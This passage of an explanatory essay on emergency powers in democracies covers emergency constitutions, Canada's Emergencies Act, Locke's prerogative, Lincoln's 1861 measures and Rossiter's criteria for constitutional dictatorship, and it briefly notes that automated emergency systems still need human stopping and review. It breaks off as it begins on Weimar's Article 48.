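# Emergency powers and prerogative in democracies, and the delegation of crisis decisions to AI

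## What emergency powers are and what any theory of them must settle

Emergency powers are authority that a government uses in a crisis and would not have in ordinary times. A government may use them to order people out of their homes, close roads, take over private property, ban public meetings, censor the press or send soldiers to do the work of police. A state of emergency is a formally declared period in which such powers apply and the government may suspend some rights or procedures.

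Emergency powers shift authority away from the legislature and the courts and towards the executive, sometimes towards a single person at its head. In a democracy, the legislature, an elected assembly such as a parliament or congress, ordinarily makes the laws. The executive carries them out. It consists of a president, or a prime minister and cabinet, and the ministries, police and armed forces under them. Courts decide what the laws mean and whether the executive has followed them. Under the rule of law, officials, like everyone else, act under public rules made beforehand, and an independent court can hold them to those rules.

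*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about 90 percent of constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014. It calls these provisions a country's "emergency constitution", though they are part of the ordinary constitution. France became the first modern nation state to adopt such provisions, in 1795, and Spain and the new republics of Latin America followed its model. Absolute monarchies had no use for them because their rulers' powers were already unlimited, so the problem of emergency powers arises only under limited government.

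### Danger, declaration and exception

People use the word "emergency" loosely, so it helps to distinguish three ideas. An emergency is an actual danger, such as a rising river or an invading army. A declared state of emergency is a legal status created by someone with the authority to declare it. To call a situation an exception is to claim that no existing legal norm foresees it, so whoever responds must act without law. The German jurist Carl Schmitt built his theory of sovereignty on that claim.

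International human rights law treats the existence of an emergency and its official declaration as separate requirements. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, allows a state to derogate, or temporarily suspend some of its obligations under the treaty. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), a state may derogate only if a public emergency threatens the life of the nation and the state has officially proclaimed a state of emergency. Even then, the duration, geographic scope and content of each measure must be limited to what the situation strictly requires. A state may never derogate from some obligations, including the bans on torture and slavery and the protection of the right to life.

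Declarations of emergency often do not coincide with actual danger. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Introduction* (2024) to their book, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency at the beginning of May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and several more were in a de facto emergency that had not been declared.

South Korea is the opposite case, in which a president declared an emergency without the danger. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, a form of emergency rule in which the military takes over functions of civil government. He cited suspicions of election fraud and an opposition majority in the National Assembly that had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials and was moving to cut his budget. The Constitutional Court of Korea removed him from office in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), finding that no crisis existed at the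 time that could objectively justify the declaration. Only two of the impeachment trials were in progress, the existing budget was still in force, and Yoon had ordinary constitutional means of fighting the Assembly. He had also skipped the required procedure, since his ministers had neither deliberated properly nor signed the declaration, and he had not promptly notified the Assembly. The Korean judge Eungi Hong stresses in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025) that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough to justify such a declaration.

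A declaration of emergency also does not settle what the government may do under it. In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and argued that a 1977 statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, therefore allowed him to impose tariffs. Hickey (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* that the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the statute did not authorize tariffs.

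### Why the problem is hard

Legislators cannot foresee every danger, so if they list the ones that count as emergencies, the next may be missing. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that only 6.9 percent of emergency constitutions named a disaster as a ground for declaring an emergency in 1950, compared with more than a third in 2017. Drafters can avoid such gaps by using broader terms. About a quarter of emergency constitutions in 2017 named "general danger" as a ground, up from about a sixth in 1950. But a phrase that covers almost any danger hardly restrains the official who invokes it. Drafters therefore face a trade-off that careful wording can shift but not remove. A narrower clause may leave the government helpless in a real crisis, while a wider one makes a false alarm easier to declare.

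The need for speed adds to the difficulty. Parliaments have to debate and courts have to hear both sides, which takes days at best, but a flood or an invasion may leave only hours to respond.

The reason against giving one person or a small group this freedom to act is that power freed from law may itself become a danger. Shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, a hurricane struck the country. Bjørnskov and Voigt recount how he used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and so established an autocratic rule that lasted for decades. The hurricane was real, but that did not prevent him from abusing the powers that came with it. In Turkey, after the failed coup of July 2016, President Erdogan declared a state of emergency under which he detained thousands of people without trial and dismissed more than 100,000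 public employees. He also secured changes to the constitution that enlarged the powers of his own office.

Emergency constitutions are meant to give governments the freedom to act in a crisis while still restraining them. Bjørnskov and Voigt call them paradoxical, because their declared goal is to restore constitutional order by temporarily suspending it. Not everyone thinks this can work. Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* (2008), sorts the usual views into two camps. Legalists hold that a state must meet a crisis entirely by legal means, and they typically write emergency powers into the constitution and surround them with constraints. Extralegalists hold that a serious crisis of state calls for a response outside the law. Legalists must explain what officials should do when the rules do not fit the danger, and extralegalists must explain what will stop an official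 who is mistaken or lying about the danger.

### Six questions, and a flood

Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that every emergency constitution must answer six questions:

1. What conditions justify a state of emergency?
2. Who has the power to declare it?
3. Who has the power to end it?
4. Who monitors whether the measures taken under it are legal?
5. Who exercises the emergency powers?
6. What additional powers does the emergency government receive?

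They write that a constitution must answer them "at least implicitly". Silence counts as an answer, because if no rule names anybody who can end the emergency, whoever holds the powers decides in practice when it ends.

To see why each answer matters, suppose a river is about to flood low-lying towns in two Canadian provinces, the provinces cannot cope, and some residents refuse to leave. The federal government wants to force them out. Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) covers this situation. The Act is an ordinary statute, so Bjørnskov and Voigt's count of constitutional provisions excludes it, but their questions apply to it equally well.

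**Conditions.** The statute lists flood as a cause of a "public welfare emergency", together with fire, earthquake, disease and pollution. The danger may be "real or imminent", so the government need not wait for the flood to begin. The danger must also be serious enough to count as a national emergency, which for a flood means that it seriously endangers lives, health or safety, exceeds the capacity or authority of a province, and cannot be dealt with effectively under any other federal law.

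**Declaring it.** The Governor in Council has the power to declare an emergency. In practice, according to the website Canadian Legal FAQs, this means the Governor General acting on the advice of the federal cabinet. The cabinet must believe on reasonable grounds that the emergency exists, and it must consult the governments of the affected provinces. If the flood had been confined to one province, the cabinet could not have acted until that province indicated that it could not deal with the emergency alone. In other countries, one person more often makes the decision. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, 81 percent of emergency constitutions in 2017 gave the head of state the right to declare an emergency, and about ten percent gave it to the whole cabinet. Just over half required some other body to approve the declaration. In Canada, approval comes after the declaration. Under Part VI of the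 *Emergencies Act*, ministers must put the declaration before both Houses of Parliament within seven sitting days if Parliament is sitting, and it is revoked if either House votes it down.

The declaration lapses after ninety days unless the cabinet continues it. The cabinet may do so more than once, for up to ninety days at a time, but must put a new motion before Parliament each time. Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can force a vote in their own House on ending the declaration sooner. The evacuation order ends with the declaration, so residents need no separate permission to return. The Roman Republic similarly had an emergency office that expired automatically after six months. A power to end an emergency is worth little, though, if the executive can prevent its use. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly demand that martial law be lifted, but Yoon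 sent soldiers and police to stop its members from meeting. The Constitutional Court found that the members managed to vote because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police acted passively.

**Monitoring legality.** A committee of both Houses, including opposition members, reviews the cabinet's use of its powers and reports at least every sixty days. Within sixty days of the end of the emergency, the cabinet must set up an inquiry, and the inquiry's report must be before Parliament within 360 days. The cabinet also remains bound by the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights. Most of this scrutiny comes too late to help the family on the evacuation bus, but it can expose a government that cleared a district for reasons unrelated to the river. The certainty of an inquiry also gives ministers a reason to keep good records.

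**Exercising the powers.** The cabinet issues the orders, but the provinces and municipalities keep control of their own police. The officers who enforce an evacuation order may therefore answer to a different government from the one that issued it. Under the French *état de siège*, or state of siege, by contrast, much of the authority passes to the military.

The cabinet may order people out of a specified area, if it arranges for their care, and may restrict travel there. It may requisition property and direct people to provide essential services they are competent to provide, with reasonable compensation. Anyone who disobeys can be fined or imprisoned, for up to five years in the most serious cases. If the declaration names a particular area, the powers apply only there. The cabinet may not use them to break a strike.

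None of this has to involve derogating from human rights treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee considers the restrictions on freedom of movement that the Covenant ordinarily allows to be generally enough in a natural catastrophe. A government can therefore need emergency powers under its own law while all its obligations under international law remain in force.

A flood is one of the easiest emergencies to identify, because anyone can see it, the affected area can be mapped, and it eventually ends. A terrorist campaign or an alleged plot against the state may have none of these features, so it matters far more who declares the emergency, because that person in effect also decides whether the conditions for one exist. Governments also break their existing emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful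 and finds that unlawful declarations are more likely during political turmoil than after natural disasters.

Even the flood can become a hard case. Suppose a dam upstream gives way at night, before the cabinet has met, and a local police chief saves a family by dragging them from their house, though she has no legal power to do so. The six answers in the statute do not settle whether she acted rightly, whether a court should punish her, or who should judge. A theory of emergency powers must settle these questions too, in terms that would not also excuse a ruler like Trujillo.

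Automated systems raise the six questions again because their designers make part of the emergency decision in advance. If an evacuation order goes out whenever a forecasting model predicts a certain water level, whoever chose the model and the level has helped decide what counts as an emergency and when it begins. Someone must still be able to stop such a system, check whether its orders are lawful, answer for their use and limit what they can compel people to do.

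## Locke on acting without the law, or against it, for the public good

The English philosopher John Locke argued that government rests on consent and must rule through settled laws. But in chapter 14 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he also gives the executive a power he calls prerogative, which is the power to act "according to discretion, for the public good" where the law is silent, and sometimes even against the law. Because prerogative must serve the public good by definition, a ruler who breaks the law to enrich himself is not exercising it.

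Leonard Feldman notes in *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* that Locke's examples of prerogative include pulling down a house to stop a fire, pardoning a convicted offender, calling and dismissing the legislature, and redrawing electoral districts that have lost their inhabitants. Only the fire is an emergency in the ordinary sense, which makes it hard to read Locke's chapter as a theory of emergency powers.

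### Why laws are not enough

Locke assumes that different people hold executive and legislative power. A monarch who also makes the laws can change any law that gets in the way.

Once the legislative and executive powers are separate, there will be times when the legislature is not sitting. In Locke's England, the king decided when Parliament met, and Charles II governed without it for almost the last four years of his reign. Locke says that if something the law does not cover happens between sessions, the executive must deal with it "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled to provide for it". The executive's authority is therefore provisional, since the decision goes back to the legislature once it can meet.

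Even a legislature that was always in session would be, in Locke's words, "usually too numerous, and so too slow" to act as quickly as carrying out a decision can require. Its members also cannot foresee every accident that may affect the public. Modern drafters face the same difficulty when they try to list the grounds for a state of emergency.

Locke also argues that a law can do harm even when nothing was overlooked, if officials apply it "with an inflexible rigour" on all occasions and to everyone within its reach. Legislators have to write in general terms, and eventually a case arises in which following the rule hurts the people it was meant to protect.

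Locke needs this argument about rigour more than the others, because slow legislatures and unforeseen events explain why somebody must act when the law gives no direction, but not why anybody may disobey a law that does. *Locke on Prerogative* (Schönegger and Sætra, 2023) borrows two labels for this difference, calling prerogative "prelegal" where no law yet applies and "anti-legal" where the executive violates an existing one. A ruler who closes a port to plague ships when no statute mentions them is much easier to defend than one who closes it when a statute requires it to stay open.

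### The house next to the fire

Locke uses a house fire to show how following the law strictly can do harm. One house is burning and the fire is about to reach the next, whose owner has done nothing wrong and whose property the law protects like everyone else's. Locke thinks the second house should be pulled down, because if officials respect the owner's rights, the fire may spread down the street.

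Locke thinks the officials are still acting under a law. The ordinary law gives way to what he calls a "fundamental law of nature and government", which is that all the members of society are to be preserved as far as possible. By a law of nature he means a moral rule that binds everyone, whether or not a government has enacted it. Governments exist to preserve their people, so an official who lets a town burn out of respect for its property laws defeats the purpose of those laws. Locke does not say here whether anyone must pay the owner for his house, whereas Canada's Emergencies Act provides for reasonable compensation.

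Locke's example of pulling down a house to stop a fire is persuasive partly because it is so simple. Anyone can see the fire, only one house is lost, and the emergency is over by morning. The case would be harder to judge if the wind might still turn, or if the official giving the order had been quarrelling with the owner for years.

In the same passage Locke says the ruler should be able to pardon a man who becomes liable under the law for an action that "may deserve reward and pardon". This bears on the police chief who drags a family from their house after a dam gives way, though she has no legal power to do so. Locke gives prerogative to whoever holds the executive power, not to every officer who means well. On his account she has broken the law, and the head of the government may and probably should pardon her. She would still have to act without knowing whether she would be pardoned.

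### Trust, and what happens when it fails

A ruler holds prerogative on trust, much as a guardian manages a child's money, and may use it only for the people's benefit. Locke thinks this arrangement usually works. People are seldom fussy about legal niceties while a ruler is plainly looking after them, and he goes so far as to write that a good prince "cannot have too much prerogative". (He pictures a human ruler throughout, and had no reason to ask whether a machine could hold such a trust.)

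Locke argues that when rulers abuse the discretion entrusted to them, the people may limit it by law. In his account, early communities were little larger than families and had few laws, so their government was almost all prerogative. Later, weak or flattered princes used their discretion for private ends, and the people limited it by law in the matters where it had hurt them. Defenders of royal power complained that such laws encroached on the king's rights. Locke answers that the king had lost nothing that belonged to him, because no ruler ever had a right to harm the people.

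Locke does not settle in chapter 14 whether a ruler may break a law meant to limit prerogative. Suppose a legislature forbids a particular emergency measure by statute, and a crisis comes in which that measure would save lives. Prerogative includes acting against the law, and Locke makes no exception for laws of this kind. If the ruler may break them, the people's power to define prerogative has little force. If he may not, legislators who failed to foresee the crisis have prevented him from acting, which is what Locke set out to avoid.

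Locke observes that prerogative was always largest in the hands of England's wisest and best princes, because the people saw them using it for the public good and did not object. Later princes inherited the wider powers and treated them as a right of the office. He therefore accepts the old saying that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to the people's liberties. A community may be right to let a particular ruler break a law and still be worse off later because it did.

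Locke then asks who is to judge whether a ruler has used the power properly. Earlier in the chapter, he writes that whether an act tends to help or hurt the people "will easily decide that question". By the end, he considers a harder case, in which the king denies that he has abused his prerogative. The legislature cannot settle the matter, because it meets only when the king calls it. Locke concludes that there is "no judge on earth" between king and legislature, and the people can only "appeal to heaven".

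In practice this means resistance, by force if necessary. De Wilde (2010), in *Locke and the State of Exception*, connects it to the last chapter of the *Second Treatise*, where Locke argues that whoever uses force without right puts himself into a state of war with the people he uses it against, and that they may defend themselves. Locke does not expect constant disorder, because he thinks people put up with a good deal and will not act until the harm is so great that most of them feel it and are tired of it.

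A right of revolution may deter a ruler from enslaving the country, but it is useless for deciding whether a particular use of prerogative, such as one evacuation or one arrest, was justified. Locke extends the appeal to "any single man" deprived of his right, yet a single man who takes up arms against the government will lose. Schönegger and Sætra add that the people have great difficulty knowing when resistance is warranted, and the ruler usually knows more about the danger than they do. The legal scholar Oren Gross, who builds on Locke's willingness to let officials act outside the law, criticises him for not properly explaining how they should be held accountable.

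### Does the constitution contain prerogative?

Scholars disagree about whether the constitution in Locke's theory grants prerogative or must accommodate a power that comes from elsewhere. If the constitution grants it, other institutions may have some standing to enforce its limits. Otherwise, only the people can stop a ruler who misuses it.

David Weaver, as de Wilde summarises him, holds that the constitution itself authorizes the executive to step outside the law. Ward (2005), in *Locke on Executive Power and Liberal Constitutionalism*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing the constitution from the ordinary laws that the legislature passes under it. An executive can therefore break a statute while acting within the constitution, which keeps his prerogative inside fundamental legal limits.

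Clement Fatovic and Ross Corbett take the opposite view. In *The Extraconstitutionality of Lockean Prerogative* (2006), Corbett argues that prerogative is beyond constitutional control because it is a natural power, which does not come from the agreement by which people set up a government. He argues that the reasoning behind prerogative implies that even a good constitution is not enough for liberal government. No constitution could fully contain prerogative, since it is used to deal with whatever the drafters got wrong.

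Locke's text offers support for both readings. He writes that the executive has this right "by the common law of nature", which supports Corbett. A few sections later he describes prerogative as the people permitting their rulers to do certain things, which sounds more like a grant. Ward's reading has trouble explaining the absence of a judge, because if the limits belong to the constitution, somebody under it ought to be able to apply them. Corbett has to explain how the people can pass a law to limit a power that is beyond constitutional control.

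Feldman shifts attention from the ruler's act to the people's judgement of it. No constitutional procedure gives the people authority to decide whether a ruler has abused prerogative, but Locke does not treat their deciding as unlawful rebellion either. They judge, in Feldman's phrase, "at the threshold of the constitutional order". They remain ordinary members of that order if they accept what the ruler did, but if they find that he has become a tyrant, they stand outside it as the people who made the government and can make another. *Constituent Force* (2026) presents Locke more generally as an early theorist of this power to create a government, because he distinguishes the society that can make its own laws from the government it has set up. I think Feldman's account fits Locke's text well, but it describes the people's position without giving them any way to act on it short of revolt.

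### A burning house and a country at war

De Wilde doubts that the argument over the constitution can settle how to restrain prerogative. Locke looks for restraint mainly in natural law, but de Wilde objects that this approach does not separate small emergencies from large ones. Officials who pull down a house set aside one rule for one owner for an evening, while a government facing invasion or civil war may suspend whole areas of the law for everybody for months. Locke treats both as justified departures from the law in circumstances that legislators did not anticipate. De Wilde argues that Locke therefore has no way to determine how long an emergency may last, or which dangers are grave enough to suspend part of the legal system and which justify breaking only a single rule.

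Locke's later examples extend prerogative to routine government. He begins with "accidents and necessities" and ends with "occasions", by which point he is discussing when and where the king should call a parliament. De Wilde sees this as a normalisation of the exception, in which prerogative becomes a regular instrument that the executive can use whenever something unexpected happens, as it constantly does.

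Schönegger and Sætra would accept much of that description without calling it a failure. They read Locke as wanting a very strong executive who can override individual rights both in emergencies and outside them, limited only by the public good. They call this side of him proto-utilitarian, meaning that he judges the executive's acts largely by what they contribute to the good of the whole community. If they are right, Locke's argument never depended on the line between an emergency and ordinary government, so he did not overlook it. This reading makes him consistent but somewhat less useful, since a democracy usually turns to a theory of emergency powers to find that line.

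Locke gives more guidance than the objection suggests. De Wilde himself points to an earlier passage in which Locke says an army commander may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but may not take the soldier's money. The order serves the purpose for which the commander has his power, and taking the money does not. In a flood, the same reasoning would let a government clear the houses near the river but not close a newspaper. Locke also says that the executive acts until the legislature can assemble, which sets a time limit, at least where the law is silent.

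Neither rule specifies how grave a danger has to be, and the time limit depends on a king who decides when the legislature assembles. De Wilde concludes that Locke did have legal standards for prerogative. The need for the act must be evident to everyone, and the ruler must keep the trust placed in him. But De Wilde calls these "soft guarantees" because no court can enforce them. He also notes how easily a government can use them to justify its own actions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration asked the public for trust and presented its measures as so plainly necessary that they needed no discussion.

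### Putting judges where Locke had none

Locke's ideas, with some additions, can support a more workable constitution. People disagree about what the public good requires, so nobody can define it in advance for every crisis. A constitution can only divide power between institutions and let them argue. On this model the executive and the legislature each hold a share of power on trust, and the executive breaks that trust by escaping the legislature's oversight, whatever good he claims to be doing. A president may exceed a statute to meet an attack, but he may not also prevent Congress from discussing it.

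On this model, prerogative lies at the far end of a range of discretion that begins with everyday decisions about how to enforce a law. In a crisis the legislature will normally defer to the executive and judge his conduct afterwards. It may accept what he did, censure him, or pass an act of indemnity, which protects officials from the legal consequences of having broken the law. Courts provide a further check. Locke described no independent judiciary, and English judges gained secure tenure only through the Act of Settlement of 1701, but later constitutions gave courts the authority to rule against the executive. In 1952 President Truman seized the American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without authority from Congress. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful, and he gave the mills back. Revolution remains possible, but only after the legislature and the courts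 have failed.

Corbett's side can fairly reply that Locke said there was no judge on earth, while the model supplies two. But Locke's reason was that the legislature depended on the king to convene it. That reason mostly no longer applies where a constitution fixes the dates of the legislature's sessions or lets it convene itself. A harder problem is that an executive may refuse to submit. Truman obeyed the court, but President Yoon sent soldiers to keep the National Assembly from meeting.

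### Lincoln in 1861

The American Civil War began on 12 April 1861, when Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in Charleston harbour. Abraham Lincoln had been president for less than six weeks. Congress was not due to meet until December, as the Library of Congress explains in *Lincoln's Message to Congress*, and Lincoln conducted the war without it for nearly three months.

Lincoln called for 75,000 militia, blockaded Confederate ports, redirected public money to defence and enlarged the regular army and navy. He also allowed the army to suspend the writ of habeas corpus along the railway lines between Philadelphia and Washington. The writ is a court order requiring whoever holds a prisoner to bring him before a judge and justify the detention, so suspending it let soldiers hold people without answering to a court.

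These acts differed in their legal basis. A statute already permitted the president to call out the militia, so he did not need prerogative to do it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and maintain a navy, so his enlargement of both was very hard to defend as lawful. His power to suspend habeas corpus was disputed, because the Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion or invasion when public safety requires it but does not say who may order it. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in *Ex parte Merryman* that only Congress could, since the clause appears in the article on legislative power. The army continued to hold John Merryman, the Maryland man whose detention had led to the case.

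When Congress met on 4 July, Lincoln said in his *Message to Congress in Special Session* that he had ordered the increases in the army and navy, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to public demand and necessity, and had trusted Congress to ratify them. He was less apologetic about suspending habeas corpus. He asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted, and the government itself go to pieces, to avoid violating that one. Locke could have asked the same question about the burning house. But Lincoln also denied that he had violated any law. He argued that the clause on suspension was written for dangerous emergencies, and that its framers could not have meant the danger to run its course until Congress could be called together.

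So Lincoln used Locke's kind of argument mostly as a fallback. Sean Mattie argues in *Prerogative and the Rule of Law in John Locke* (2010) that Locke's constitution provides no way to judge whether a ruler has used prerogative rightly, whereas Lincoln recognised that the American Constitution and Congress supplied a strong executive power compatible with the rule of law.

Congress approved some of what Lincoln had done. In August 1861 it added a clause to a soldiers' pay bill, validating his orders concerning the army, navy, militia and volunteers as if Congress had authorized them beforehand. The clause did not mention habeas corpus, and a broader resolution that would have approved his suspension of the writ never passed. In March 1863 Congress finally passed a statute allowing the president to suspend the writ during the rebellion.

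Lincoln easily meets several of Locke's conditions. An armed rebellion threatened the existence of the state, and everyone could see it. The legislature was not sitting, and his measures had a public purpose. It is less clear that he acted alone only until Congress could "conveniently" assemble. His proclamation of 15 April, which called out the militia, also summoned Congress, but for a date eleven weeks away. Washington was unsafe and briefly cut off that April, which excuses some of the delay but perhaps not all of it. By the time members arrived, Lincoln had already enlarged the army. Refusing to ratify this would have meant disbanding troops in the middle of a war, so their approval is weaker evidence that he had acted rightly than it would have been if they could easily have refused.

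Lincoln did more than Locke asked in one respect, because he reported his actions to Congress and submitted them for its approval, which it could have refused. He also expected the voters to judge him. In *Lincoln's Habeas Corpus Precedent*, Gary Schmitt quotes a letter in which Lincoln wrote that a president who abuses the power is in the people's hands, to be dealt with by the means they have reserved to themselves in the Constitution. Schmitt treats this as a modification of Locke, and it is a considerable one, because elections and impeachment replace Locke's appeal to heaven. Neither would have helped Merryman, who stayed in custody despite a ruling from the Chief Justice in his favour.

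Whether American presidents hold anything like Locke's prerogative is still disputed. Some scholars think it safer for a president to act openly outside the Constitution than to stretch it to cover what he wants to do. *The problematic but seductive call of prerogative power* (Verbois, 2024) criticises this view. Locke's worry that later rulers will cite a good prince's actions as precedent applies either way. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus with a rebellion under way a few miles from his capital, and a later president can cite that in very different circumstances.

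## Rossiter on temporary dictatorship under a constitution

In his message to Congress of July 1861, Lincoln also asked whether the government of every republic must be either too strong for the people's liberties or too weak to survive. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter took up the question in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) and thought the answer was no. Free countries had repeatedly given their governments something close to dictatorial power in a crisis and had remained free afterwards. He called the practice constitutional dictatorship, meaning a temporary concentration of power meant to save a constitutional order and then give way to it. His standard was the Roman Republic, where the dictator was a lawful official with a specific task to complete.

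### The Roman dictator

Rome divided executive power so thoroughly that its government could deadlock. Two consuls held office together for a year, and each could veto the other. Tribunes, who protected the common people, could also block a consul's actions, and citizens could appeal serious sentences to an assembly.

If the Senate judged that the Republic was in grave danger, it could propose that the consuls appoint a dictator. The consuls could also propose this themselves, but they needed the Senate's approval. One consul then named the dictator, but he could not name himself. An assembly formally conferred the dictator's authority, and the process rarely took more than two or three days.

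Each dictator received a particular task. Rossiter counts about ninety dictatorships over three centuries. About fifty were for "getting things done", which usually meant winning a war, and at least four were for suppressing civil disorder. Other dictators held elections when the usual officials were unavailable. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Imperiosus became dictator solely to hammer in a ceremonial nail, which the Romans hoped would end a plague. He tried to treat the post as a full military command, and the tribunes made him resign.

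A Roman dictator could raise as many soldiers as he wanted and execute people without appeal. According to Rossiter, he held office for at most six months and had to resign as soon as his task was done. He could not draw on the treasury without the Senate's consent, start an offensive war without the people's consent, or judge civil lawsuits. He could not pass statutes either, though his decrees had the force of law while he was in office. Above all, he had to leave the constitution as he found it. In the best-known story, which is partly legend, Cincinnatus left his plough to become dictator, defeated the enemy and was back on his farm after sixteen days.

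The Roman dictatorship declined as Rome changed. By 300 BC citizens could appeal against a dictator's sentences, and by the end of the next century tribunes could veto his acts, which left him little freer than a consul. Rome's wars had also moved from Italy to places such as Spain and Greece, where a governor could deal with them. The last of the old dictators left office in 202 BC. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC to legitimise his rule after a civil war, and Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life.

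Historians have since corrected parts of Rossiter's account, including his claim that nobody ever broke the six-month limit. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, reports Marc de Wilde's finding that six of the 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed well beyond it, apparently without controversy. The Romans cared more that a dictator should not stay longer than necessary. Dictators also legislated, and the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, whose work van den Berge draws on, identifies seven whose laws significantly changed the structure of government. Van den Berge traces the more legalistic picture largely to Theodor Mommsen, a nineteenth-century German scholar who tried to reconstruct Roman constitutional law as a closed system of rules. Van den Berge thinks informal restraints probably mattered more than legal ones, especially *fides*, a duty of good faith towards the public that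 was religious and moral as well as legal.

If he is right, a modern constitution cannot reproduce Rome's record by copying the six-month limit. Rossiter partly anticipated this, since he thought only the sacred character of the office could explain why no dictator in three centuries had used it to overthrow the Republic.

### Why a democracy would need a dictator

Rossiter argues that democratic government, with its debates, divided powers and civil liberties, is designed for peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great national crisis. In a crisis it must therefore change, but only as far as the danger requires. The government gains power and the people lose some of their rights. The only legitimate purpose of this temporary dictatorship is to preserve the state's independence, its existing constitutional order and the people's liberties, and it must end when the crisis does.

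That purpose separates Rossiter's dictator from Hitler. Carl Schmitt had earlier drawn a similar distinction between a commissioned dictator, who protects a constitution, and a sovereign one, who replaces it. Rossiter recognised three kinds of crisis that could justify such a regime: war, rebellion and economic depression. Including depression is surprising because it has no enemy to defeat and no obvious end.

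Rossiter's historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. He says that any free state without a means of taking dictatorial action failed to survive its first real crisis, but he also says that no free state has ever been without one. If the second claim is true, there are no cases against which to test the first. His four modern cases (the United States, Britain, France, and Germany from 1919 to 1933) show that democracies used such powers and that three of them remained democracies, but not how those three would have fared with milder measures.

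### Three forms of crisis government

Rossiter uses the term "executive dictatorship" for the mainly military emergency rule that governments adopt against invasion or rebellion. In June 1848 the French Constituent Assembly placed Paris in a state of siege, which lasted until October, and gave General Cavaignac power to restore order there. A law passed the following year allowed the army, during a state of siege, to search homes by day or night, ban publications and meetings that it thought likely to cause disorder, and try civilians for crimes against public order.

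In a legislative dictatorship the executive makes the laws, usually because parliament has lent it that power through an enabling act. Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, passed one in October 1923, when inflation was destroying the currency. The act let Gustav Stresemann's cabinet decree whatever financial, economic and social measures it considered absolutely necessary, with a few exceptions such as changes to working hours. It was to expire by the end of March 1924, or earlier if the parties in the government changed. The cabinet issued 36 decrees in three weeks and created a new currency. Then the Social Democrats left the coalition, and the act lapsed.

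A war government combines both kinds of power. In the United States during the Second World War, Congress let the executive make laws on prices, the army ruled Hawaii under martial law, and the government forced tens of thousands of American citizens from their homes on the Pacific coast. Rossiter considers the American case a success because the country was still a democracy afterwards. But martial law in Hawaii did not fully end until October 1944, long after the initial threat of invasion had passed. More than a year later, in 1946, the Supreme Court ruled that military courts there had no right to try two civilians for ordinary crimes.

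### The eleven criteria

Rossiter described the institutions of constitutional dictatorship as "political and social dynamite", and he proposed eleven criteria for judging any use of them. Three concern entry into the emergency regime:

1. A government should begin a constitutional dictatorship only if it is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
2. The people who will hold the dictatorial power should never make the decision to begin it.
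3. The government should make specific provision for ending the dictatorship before it begins.

Four concern conduct:

4. The government should follow constitutional or legal requirements whenever it uses emergency powers or reorganises itself.
5. It should change institutions, rights and procedures no more than the particular crisis absolutely requires.
6. Its measures should never be permanent in character or effect.
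7. The people who run the dictatorship should represent every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the constitutional order, so crisis government should be coalition government.

The other four concern exit:

8. Somebody must remain ultimately responsible for every action taken under the dictatorship.
9. The people who hold the dictatorial power should never make the decision to end it.
10. The dictatorship should not outlast the crisis for which it began.
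11. Afterwards, the country should return as completely as possible to the political and governmental conditions that existed before.

The second and ninth criteria separate the person who uses the power from whoever decides that it is needed. A leader who stands to gain power has a reason to find an emergency, and once he has the power, he has a reason to keep finding one. Even a conscientious leader who has worked eighteen hours a day on a crisis may sincerely believe that the country cannot yet manage without him.

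Rome kept the dictator out of the decision to start a dictatorship more strictly than out of the decision to end it. A consul had to choose someone else as dictator. The dictator was normally expected to resign on his own, but the tribunes could force him out if the emergency had clearly passed.

A French law of 1878 applied the principle to both the start and the end of a state of siege. Normally only parliament could declare one, for named places and a fixed period, and it lapsed automatically unless parliament renewed it. If parliament was in recess, the president could declare one on his ministers' advice, but both chambers then met automatically two days later, and it continued only if both agreed. If the lower house had been dissolved, then until elections were complete he could declare one only in a foreign war, and he had to call elections and reassemble parliament as quickly as possible.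 The law thus allowed the executive to act first in some sudden emergencies without letting it decide alone how long the state of siege lasted.

Lincoln fails the second criterion, because he began his emergency measures of 1861 on his own authority. He may also fail the fourth, since he admitted that some of the measures might not be strictly legal. Yet he is one of Rossiter's heroes. Rossiter accepted that leaders sometimes break the law to save the state, though he called the doctrine of necessity "little better than a rationalization" of illegal action. His criteria are standards for judging a crisis government, and he could admire a government that fell short of them.

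### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 is the hardest test. Article 48 allowed the president to take the measures necessary to restore public safety and order if they were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and temporarily suspend seven fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and assembly. He had to inform the Reichstag immediately and revoke his measures if it demanded this, and the chancellor or a minister had to countersign his orders. The article called for a national law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

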